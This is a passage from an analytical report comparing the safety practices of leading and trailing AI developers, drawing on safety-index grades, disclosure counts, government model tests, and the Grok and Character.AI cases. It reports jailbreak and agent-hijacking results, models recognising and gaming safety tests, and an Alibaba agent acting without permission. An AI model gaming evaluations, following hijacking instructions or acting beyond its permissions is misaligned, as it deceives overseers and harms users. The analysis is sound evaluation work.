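If fame is enough to make a trailing developer respond to criticism, xAI should have responded much as OpenAI did.

X did respond, but more slowly and in smaller steps. Requests for Grok to undress people in photographs spread on X at the end of December 2025 and made international news in early January. Elon Musk at first joked about some of the images, then put the responsibility on users, warning that those who made illegal images would face consequences. On 9 January, X restricted image editing to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this simply made creating unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

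The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia and Ofcom's investigation all began between those two dates. The order of events suggests that X gave way to governments more than to the press, although governments might not have acted without the press. When Reuters reporters tested Grok a few weeks after the fix, it still produced sexualised images of real people in response to most of their requests, including some where they said the person hadn't consented.

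Meta, like xAI, was famous and behind its leading rivals, but it acted before the story about its rules appeared. Meta depends on advertisers and on parents who let teenagers use its apps, and it was already facing lawsuits over harm to children. xAI's owner was openly contemptuous of the established press and had sold Grok as less restricted than its rivals. Some customers may have liked Grok better for the behaviour that critics condemned. In the simple condition, this gives xAI a low *x*, which can offset a very high *d*.

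Grok's failure was also easy to notice because the altered pictures appeared in public under the original photographs. Little-known "nudify" apps had offered the same service in private for years with far less outcry. Some people who could no longer use Grok in this way may have moved to those apps, which would be displacement in the full sense, but there are no figures on how many did.

### Report cards

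Scandals happen irregularly, and each concerns one company. Public grading of AI developers is more like the hygiene grades posted in restaurant windows, because every developer on the list faces the same questions at the same time. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey for its safety index and publishes which of them answered.

In December 2025, five of the eight companies in the index had done so. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that had not. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said companies had begun to take the index more seriously, and cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example. Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index having an effect, but his example is specific.

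In the next edition, in July 2026, Meta responded, but xAI, which had responded to the previous edition, did not. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai as the companies that responded. The total was five in both editions, but the index grew from eight companies to nine with the addition of Mistral, which did not respond. Four of the five American companies responded in each edition. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place overall, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

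Two famous trailing developers swapped places, whereas companies with poor results should have moved in the same direction if grading had worked as the restaurant cards did. xAI withdrew from the survey in the half-year after the Grok scandal. More exposure may have made it less open, though nobody outside the company can say whether the two are connected. Z.ai's answers are more relevant to the displacement claim, because the better-known DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't respond. The theory of newcomers and trust would predict this of a little-known company that wants foreign customers.

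Meta's better result is weak evidence that grading made it safer. Answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, and the answers also supply information on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. A company can therefore improve its result by explaining what it already does. Meta also published a fuller safety framework in this period, but so did its American competitors, and the institute notes that legal deadlines in the US and the EU were approaching. Those deadlines, rather than the index, could explain the new framework.

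Restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced and look in the kitchen, but the index relies on public documents and what companies choose to disclose, so a developer can withhold information that would lower its grade. A developer loses credit for not answering, which gives it some reason to respond, but customers who have never heard of the index won't judge the developer for failing to answer.

### Failures that users can't see

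Flattery, sexual conversations with children and altered photographs all reach users directly. Anyone who sees a screenshot can understand what went wrong. The developer can then block the behaviour, and outsiders can retest the product. Reuters needed only a few reporters with accounts to find that Grok's restrictions sometimes failed.

Public exposure doesn't work this way when a developer skips a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The skipped test leaves no screenshot to share, and an outsider who tries to check the model may lack the expertise or the legal right. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether exposure improves testing for catastrophic risks. A company might even move people off less visible work to make quick repairs to its chatbot.

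xAI's record after the Grok scandal fits this worry. X changed the image editor in January. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence ran to early June, still found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also found large gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities, and no procedure that connected a failed test to a decision about release. The scandal had forced a change to the feature that people complained about, and the reviewers saw little beyond it.

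Leading developers have also resisted criticism about catastrophic risk. Experts condemned the weakened pause pledges, but in July 2026 the institute was still urging Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course. The weaker pledges had not visibly affected ordinary customers, and keeping a pledge to stop development costs a company far more than keeping a rule about romantic conversations.

OpenAI's exit agreements are the exception among the four scandals because they limited what outsiders could learn about the company's other conduct. A former employee who can criticise the company without losing a fortune can say whether it cut a test short. Ending the agreements made it more likely that somebody would report the next failure, including one that users would never notice, though it didn't make any model safer.

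OpenAI's embarrassment doesn't seem to have changed practice everywhere. Two years later, the institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, saying this undermined a whistleblowing policy that looked reasonable on paper. One agreement can't show what Meta asks of AI researchers who leave, but Meta chose to enforce this one even after seeing the embarrassment of OpenAI, a competitor for the same staff.

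## Do trailing developers take fewer safety measures?

Most trailing developers do seem to take fewer safety measures than the leaders, but the gap in safety measures is smaller than the gap in what they publish. On average, expert reviewers scored the three leading developers about three times as high as six trailing ones, partly because the leaders document more of their work. Government testers who examined models directly found weak safeguards in models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and mixed results in one from Z.ai. Some trailing developers have also taken safety measures that involved some sacrifice.

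### The reviewers' grades

For its summer 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmarks, news reports and the survey of companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the categories they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators within a category mattered most. The grades were converted to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and each company's score is its average across the categories.

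| Developer | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
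| Mistral | 0.33 | F | — | F | F |

The three leading developers averaged 2.32, and the six trailing developers averaged 0.75. Every leading developer scored higher than every trailing one, but none got higher than a C+.

The gap seems to have widened since the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which collected evidence until 8 November 2025. Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek dropped, Alibaba stayed where it was and only Meta improved. OpenAI also dropped, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the change may be tiny. Part of xAI's drop may be due to two indicators that the institute added to the current-harms category, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. xAI had just been through the Grok scandal and was seeking military work without the limits that Anthropic insisted on.

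The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Reviewers with other views might give less weight to existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. But leaving this category out would not narrow the gap between the leaders and the trailing developers. All six trailing developers got an F in it and the leaders got only a D+ or D, so the gap there is no wider than in the index as a whole.

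### What silence does to a grade

Suppose two developers each test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and both find that it could not, but only one publishes the result. Reviewers can give that developer credit, but they can't distinguish the other from a developer that never ran the test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a developer can earn credit for an exaggerated report but not for a real, undisclosed test.

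Disclosing little lowers a developer's grade more in some categories than in others. Grades for risk assessment rest mainly on what developers report about their own tests, and reviewers found little to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. On safety frameworks, companies without one got some credit for signing general commitments, and Z.ai and Alibaba got a little more for having dedicated safety teams. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information on whistleblowing. Some saw nothing to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against employees.

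The current-harms category depends less on disclosure, because outsiders can run benchmarks and read the news. Z.ai and Alibaba did much better here than in risk assessment, where they got an F and OpenAI and Google got a C+, a gap of about 2.3 grade points. In current harms, they got a C- and OpenAI and Google got a C, a gap of about 0.3. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than they had expected.

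This comparison makes the smaller companies look better than they should, though. Reviewers lowered OpenAI's and Google's grades over alleged self-harm and wrongful deaths, and companies with more users face more such allegations. On the benchmarks, Anthropic and OpenAI did best, and Mistral and DeepSeek did significantly worse than the others.

A lack of disclosure doesn't explain every low grade either. Z.ai got an F for risk assessment even though it answered the institute's survey, which gave it a chance to describe unpublished tests. xAI published a framework and some test results, so reviewers could identify specific omissions, such as the lack of any data on whether its models could carry out AI research.

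The leading developers also omit some safety measures. No company in the index ran a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm, and almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own internal use of a model. It said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute criticised OpenAI for this, but did not make the same criticism of the companies that hadn't disclosed their timing.

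### Counting published test results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, measured only the publication of safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. A release counted only if the researchers could match a published safety result to that model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 releases met this standard and only nine (1.1% of the 857) had a result available by launch.

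For 22 of the 31 releases, the result came out after people could already use the model. This timing matters most for open-weight models, because users could still learn of a bad result, but the developer could not recall copies they had already downloaded.

The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Another 13 had some safety information but no result that the researchers could tie to the model. A general statement about the company's safety policy, for example, would not have counted as such a result.

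The 3.6% figure is easy to misread because it gives every release the same weight, whether it is a flagship or a small variant. A company that publishes a thorough report on its best model and then releases nineteen small versions without one would score only 5%, even if the small versions posed almost no danger. The count also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few companies anywhere published such results. And it covers only Chinese developers, so it can't show how much more often American ones publish. Google and Meta also release many small models, which could lower their scores on the same count.

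China Economic Review notes that the companies may also have tested their models privately. Chinese law requires security assessments for many public chatbots, so some of the 813 releases probably underwent tests whose results were never published. According to Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese companies can also register models for safety assessments by CAICT, a government-backed research institute that issues certificates and publicises results. Customers can learn something about a model from such a certificate even if the developer publishes nothing.

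Still, these objections don't fully explain the result. Some of these companies were publishing detailed technical reports on how well their models could write code or solve math problems. They had the staff and were used to publishing, but their reports rarely covered safety.

### Some small developers are more open than the leaders

The trailing developers in both of these comparisons are mostly companies trying to catch up with the leaders. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, covers a wider range of developers. It gave thirteen companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and the use of their models.

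IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) scored highest. None of them is near the front in capability, and Writer and AI21 Labs are small companies that most people have never heard of. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, followed by DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26), Mistral (18), and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney (14 each).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google average just under 41, and so do the other ten companies. The five trailing developers that also appear in the safety index (DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI) average 24. Whether trailing developers look secretive therefore depends on which ones a researcher includes. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and security staff ask where a model came from before the business signs a contract. This fits the theory that a newcomer needs to earn trust, at least when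 its customers can check.

However, most of this index is not about safety testing. A company can describe its training data in detail and still run few tests for dangerous capabilities. IBM's score of 95 shows that a trailing developer can be very open, but it does not show that IBM's models are safer than Anthropic's.

### Testing the models directly

Outsiders can test a model themselves instead of relying on what its developer discloses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has done this with several Chinese models.

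In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Its testers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

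These very large differences are in how the models behave, not in what DeepSeek wrote about them. Open weights may not explain them either, since the American models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had released. But NIST gives only combined figures for the American models, so gpt-oss may have done worse than the rest. DeepSeek has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

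Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers three kinds of safeguard:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 | Compared with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking of agents through emails, calendar entries and documents | None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded | Resisted specially designed attacks better than other open-weight models, but less well than closed American ones |
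| 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, with or without a public jailbreak | — |
| Ten longer tasks that involved building software exploits | Never refused | — |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered many | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |

GLM-5.2 seems to have refused hacking requests mainly when the user made a malicious purpose obvious, so someone who wanted to misuse it could leave the purpose out. But jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which would have limited their use to an attacker.

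Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month later, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Testers found that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations, whereas Z.ai had trained the weaker GLM-5.2 to refuse openly malicious requests.

The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. When the DeepSeek results came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, which advocates direct US action against Chinese developers, describes the safeguards on Chinese models as consistently weak. That description is too strong, given how well GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. The findings on Kimi K3 are harder to dismiss as American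 politics, because Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated the model jointly with CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### Open weights complicate the comparison

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers without extra filters. It tested the American models through cloud services, with all the protections that the public versions have, including separate programs that block dangerous requests. So part of the gap may come from filters outside the model. Z.ai's own service may have filters too, but CAISI didn't test it.

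The comparison was still reasonable, because anyone with enough computing power can use GLM-5.2 without filters, and a criminal presumably would. The results may understate the danger, because CAISI tried only different ways of asking, and people can also alter an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

Releasing the weights is therefore a safety decision as well as a way to attract users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, partly for commercial reasons, so they can still add filters or cut off people who misuse them. If open weights count as a missing safeguard, many trailing developers take fewer precautions almost by definition. If they don't, the fair comparison is between the models themselves, which puts GLM-5.2 closer to the American models than the published results suggest.

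Another problem with all such tests is that models increasingly recognise them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse with real users, so a good result is less reassuring than it used to be. A bad result, such as Kimi K3's, is still worrying because the model helped with the attacks even though it might have recognised the test.

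### Safety measures that cost something

For its next model, however, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have.

Moonshot accepted a weaker model for the sake of safety while it was competing on capability. Leaving material out of training also suits an open-weight developer. Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, but to add knowledge the model never learned, they would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and money.

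But the reduction was modest. The previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November. A leading developer with a closed model could have kept the full training data and restricted who used the hacking abilities. Moonshot couldn't restrict access once the weights were public, so a reduction of this size leaves a good deal of risk.

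None of this appears in the measures of published practice. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Moonshot, and SemiAnalysis stopped counting five weeks before the release. The change came three months after the British and American testers criticised Kimi K3, but there is no evidence that their report prompted it.

Z.ai took further safety measures after the index's reviewers had collected their evidence. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes a billion-dollar investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and a staged release of GLM-5.3. A staged release gives some people access before others, which allows time to find problems or fix vulnerable software. This suited GLM-5.3, which had built working attacks on Firefox in the controlled test. The article ranks both steps among the most significant any Chinese developer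 had taken on the risks of frontier models.

Earlier in the year, the Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with being more transparent than its Chinese peers and with building some safety research into its products. But its reviewers objected that Z.ai left the most serious risks entirely to the government, which they called "complete passivity". A large investment in interpretability would answer some of that criticism if the work influences what Z.ai releases.

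The reviewers also found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' or developers' wishes. They judged that the company had responded properly after one of its AI agents took actions without permission. xAI had published some of the standing instructions it gives Grok, while Google had published none for Gemini.

Chinese developers in general may be taking safety more seriously. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that the country's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary. If so, the gap by December was already smaller than the June grades indicate. But one investment and a few careful releases are too little to establish a trend, and most of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count have done nothing comparable in public.

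### Is the gap in conduct or only in publication?

The best evidence comes from comparing models of similar capability. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards with safety results for those models, but Z.ai published no benchmark results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, safeguards or the security of agents.

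Yet GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. Something Z.ai did in training must have produced this resistance, but the company reported no tests of it and so got no credit. In this case, the gap between Z.ai and the leading developers was mainly in what they published.

On biology, Z.ai acted differently from the American developers. Whatever tests it ran in private, it released a model that answered sensitive questions much more readily than theirs did. Lower capability doesn't seem to be the reason, since CAISI's safeguard tests included Opus 4.6 for comparison. Z.ai may have decided that the questions were harmless, and CAISI measured only how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. But if Z.ai had tested carefully and found a danger, it very probably wouldn't have left the safeguard this weak.

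Companies differ in how much their poor grades reflect unpublished safety measures rather than absent ones. Alibaba's grade may be largely due to a lack of publication, because it did well on benchmarks and badly in the categories that depend on documents. DeepSeek and Mistral did badly on both, so any undisclosed precautions probably wouldn't change their assessments much. xAI's problems were visible in its own documents and in Grok's public behavior. Moonshot's conduct changed from one model to the next, so a single grade for the company would have been out of date within months.

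Direct tests can show how a finished model behaves, but not whether the developer looked for dangerous capabilities before release or would have withheld the model if it had found any. A model released without such checks may be harmless only because it is too weak to be dangerous, and the developer's next model may be capable enough to be dangerous. In mid-2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no published framework that committed them to checking for dangerous capabilities.

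## Does low visibility itself cause weaker safety?

Low visibility explains some risky decisions, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason trailing developers take fewer safety measures. The best example of its effect is Character.AI, which two engineers founded after Google refused to release their chatbot. However, xAI and DeepSeek have poor safety grades despite being famous, and Anthropic already had the best grade when the press hardly wrote about it. Money, customers and national law can explain much of the same pattern.

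### What Google had to lose

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT appeared. Its makers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted Google to open it to outside researchers, build it into the Google Assistant and later offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

About a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company was losing its lead to less cautious rivals. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, answered that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", BGR reports. Dean and Sundar Pichai said that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would damage its reputation more. They feared that a chatbot's errors would make people doubt its more trusted products too,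 according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which draws on a CNBC report of the meeting.

Dean was talking about how much Google could lose, which is different from how likely outsiders were to notice a mistake. ChatGPT's mistakes were easy to notice, since users were already posting screenshots of its answers. The simple condition for when safety pays can include this difference. Let *B* be what a company earns from its older products, and *y* the share of this that it loses after a scandal over its chatbot. Safety then pays if

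*d* · (*x* · *b* + *y* · *B*) > *c*

Suppose outsiders watch two companies equally closely (*d* = 0.4), and *x*, *b* and *c* are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A start-up with no older products can expect to lose 0.08, so it cuts safety spending. A company that earns 20 from other products and would lose 1% of those earnings can expect to lose 0.16, so it pays for safety. Closer scrutiny could still change the start-up's decision, but only if it raised *d* above 0.5.

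Dean said in his answer that Google was already using language models "under the covers" of its products and hesitated only over products that would feature them prominently. Visibility may explain the difference, since users are less likely to blame a language model for a poor search result than for an offensive reply. But Google may also have judged the hidden uses safer, because a model that works in the background can't insult anyone or give medical advice.

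Google's executives also gave other reasons. They told De Freitas and Shazeer that the chatbot fell short of company standards for "safety and fairness", according to Digital Trends. That December, James Manyika, a senior vice president, publicly listed dangers ranging from lost jobs to deliberate misuse (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). At the staff meeting, Pichai and Dean were answering employees who thought Google was too slow, so they had reason to present slowness as prudence.

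Google later abandoned Bubble Characters, a chatbot for young people. Fortune (2023) reported that the decision followed an open letter from Senator Michael Bennet to Pichai and other technology executives, but that it was unclear whether concerns about children had led to it. By then, a smaller company already offered teenagers a similar product.

### Character.AI took the risk Google declined

De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or companions. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), Shazeer said they left because there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" and they wanted to move as fast as possible. He said they began with companions because a company can launch one quickly. A chatbot that acts as a doctor has to be very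 careful about false information, he explained, but a friend is only entertainment and may make things up.

Google's exposure kept a product off the market, and the two engineers behind it then built a similar one at a company with less to lose. This displaced the risk without anyone having to become more careless. The engineers already wanted to take the risk, and they chose a place where they could. A more cautious pair might have founded an equally obscure company and run it carefully.

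Character.AI grew large before it drew much scrutiny. By September 2023 it had millions of daily users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit against the company in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son had long exchanges with one of its chatbots and died by suicide. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states began investigating the company after that suit.

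In late 2024 the technology site Futurism found popular chatbots on Character.AI devoted to eating disorders, self-harm and school shootings, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things*. Anyone with an account could have found them. Character.AI is good evidence that a company with a huge audience can still have a low *d*, because its users were mostly young and few reporters or officials were looking.

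Character.AI changed its policy for minors after it came under scrutiny. In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's suit proceed, holding that Garcia had properly alleged a duty to take precautions, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In October 2025, facing more lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several suits. The filings contained no admission of liability.

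Google was a defendant because the founders had developed the underlying technology there and because it had rehired them in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal. The judge found the complaint sufficient to proceed on the claim that Google had contributed substantially to the product. A famous company therefore can't always leave a risk to an obscure one and benefit later without facing legal claims itself. The founders lost little professionally. Shazeer helped lead Google's Gemini models, and OpenAI hired him in June 2026.

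Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that exposure ruins careless developers.

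The sale raised the question of visibility again. In November, Character.AI chose an opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company incorporated one day earlier, and asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed deal covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts and placed no limits on what the buyer could do with them. Forty-two attorneys general objected.

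Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) adds that the buyer will not receive accounts of users under 18 or the attached data. The attorneys general had asked for children's conversations to be excluded, so their scrutiny probably helped. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

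If the sale goes through, a well-known chatbot service will belong to an owner the public knows almost nothing about. The states have warned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors. However, the attorneys general now know the service well, so the new owner will find it harder to escape notice than Character.AI's founders did in 2022.

### Three image generators in 2022

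Image generators are a second case where a less exposed company released what better-known ones held back. Google announced its Imagen system in May 2022 and demonstrated text-to-image systems to reporters that autumn, but it didn't let the public use them freely. OpenAI, which was much less famous before ChatGPT, let people use DALL-E 2 from April, at first through a waiting list. It had removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data and blocked requests for such pictures and for images of public figures.

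Stability AI, a London start-up that few people had heard of, released Stable Diffusion in August. Anyone could download the model and run it at home. The licence banned harmful uses and the software filtered sexual images, but users could disable the filter by changing a little code. People soon used the model to make pornographic pictures of celebrities. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 the following month but kept its restrictions.

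The three companies' caution matched their fame at the time, with Google the most careful and Stability AI the least. Stability AI became more careful after it became famous. In September, Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress, complained to the White House about the release. Version 2.0, released in November, was trained on data with most sexual images filtered out, and many users objected to the change.

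Midjourney doesn't fit the idea that low visibility itself weakens safety. It was a small, self-funded laboratory when it opened its image generator to the public in July 2022, but it kept the model on its own servers and blocked words associated with gore and sex. An obscure company could therefore restrict its product if it wanted to. Stability AI made open release its main selling point and sought publicity for it, which a company trying to avoid notice would hardly have done. Its founder's belief in open models therefore explains the release at least as well as the company's obscurity does. Visibility better explains Stability AI's later filter, though the company may have tightened the model for legal reasons too.

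### Coverage and safety grades

If visibility made developers careful, those the press covered most in 2025 should have had better safety scores in 2026. The table compares shares of press coverage with scores from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The 2025 shares are for each developer's main chatbot or model, and the 2026 shares are for companies.

| Developer | Coverage in 2025 | Coverage, January–June 2026 | Safety score, summer 2026 |
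|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36% | 21% | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 19% | 2% | 0.47 |
| Google | 11% | 16% | 2.01 |
| Anthropic | 4% | 17% | 2.66 |
| xAI | — | 6% | 0.65 |
| Meta | — | 4% | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | — | 2% | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | — | Not ranked | 0.88 |
| Mistral | — | Not ranked | 0.33 |

A rank correlation compares the order of two lists. It ranges from 1, when the orders are the same, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. For the four developers with 2025 figures, the correlation between coverage and grades is −0.4, so more coverage went with slightly worse grades. But four cases are too few to prove anything, since nine of their 24 possible orders give a correlation of −0.4 or lower.

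By contrast, 2026 coverage has a correlation of 0.77 with the safety scores across all nine companies, counting Z.ai and Mistral as tied for last. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the three leading developers and the rest, so it is weaker evidence for the displacement claim than it appears. Among the six trailing developers alone, the correlation is only 0.26. The leaders also have more money and staff, and either could have raised their scores.

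A developer's caution may also bring it more coverage. Much of Anthropic's coverage in early 2026 came from its refusal to let the Pentagon use its model without limits. The reviewers were looking at military use in the same months, so that decision could have raised both Anthropic's coverage and its safety score.

Following a single company over time avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's coverage rose from 4% to 17%, but its grade was C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index. It was already careful by its competitors' standards when it received little coverage, and it didn't become noticeably more careful as coverage grew. It also weakened its pledge to pause development. CARMA also found that, despite its emphasis on safety, Anthropic didn't receive much more favourable coverage than its rivals did in 2025, so praise from the press can't have been much of a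 reward.

DeepSeek's case is less clear. The company became famous in January 2025, but American government testers still found its safeguards very weak that September, so eight months of fame had evidently not fixed them. Its grade then fell from D to F as press interest faded, which is what the displacement claim predicts. But some of the index's indicators had changed, and the coverage figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 figure is a product's share and the 2026 figure is a company's.

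xAI counts against visibility more clearly. It had more coverage than any other trailing developer and was notorious after the Grok scandal, yet it scored lower than Z.ai, which most people outside the industry have never heard of. Mistral, the least covered along with Z.ai, scored lowest of all. Obscure companies can be found at both ends of the trailing group.

### Start-ups and giants in China

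Among Chinese developers, which all operate under the same government, the more visible companies published safety results less often. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 2% of releases from the four large companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and 6.3% of releases from five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). Almost everyone in China uses something made by the large companies, while few people outside the industry know MiniMax or StepFun.

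The percentages exaggerate the difference. They imply roughly 20 results from 320 releases for the start-ups and 11 from 535 for the large companies. That is about 64 releases per start-up and 134 per large company, so the large companies' percentage would be lower even if every company reported on the same number of models. The start-ups published about four results each, and the large companies just under three.

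A company can also be well known without being well known for its AI. Tencent's users know it for messaging and games, and may not notice which model answers their questions, whereas DeepSeek is a start-up known mainly for its models. Still, the comparison shows that being part of a well-known company is not enough to make a developer publish safety results, even in the same country and industry.

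### Money and staff

Safety work needs researchers, computing power and time, which a poor company lacks. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's court declaration, reports that Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. A company that loses money every month has a strong reason to spend little on moderators, whether or not anyone is watching. Character.AI later saved money by cutting staff and adapting open-weight models instead of building its own.

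Many Chinese developers face a similar shortage. Egypt Independent reports that limited capital and restricted access to advanced chips still hold them back, though some have raised huge sums on the stock market. Safety tests take up computing time that these companies could otherwise use for training.

But a lack of money can't explain weak safety at Alibaba, which is far richer than Z.ai and got almost the same score, or at xAI, which could afford one of the largest training runs on record. Rich companies can also decide that safety isn't worth paying for.

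One way to separate the effect of money from that of visibility is to find a developer that suddenly became richer without becoming better known. If it then began to test more, lack of money had been the obstacle. A private funding round is a better test than a stock-market listing, which brings publicity and disclosure duties along with the money. Moonshot's investors valued it at more than $20 billion in May 2026, and in October it accepted a weaker model to reduce the model's hacking skills. But British and American testers had criticised its previous model between those dates, so both money and scrutiny had increased.

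### What the founders want

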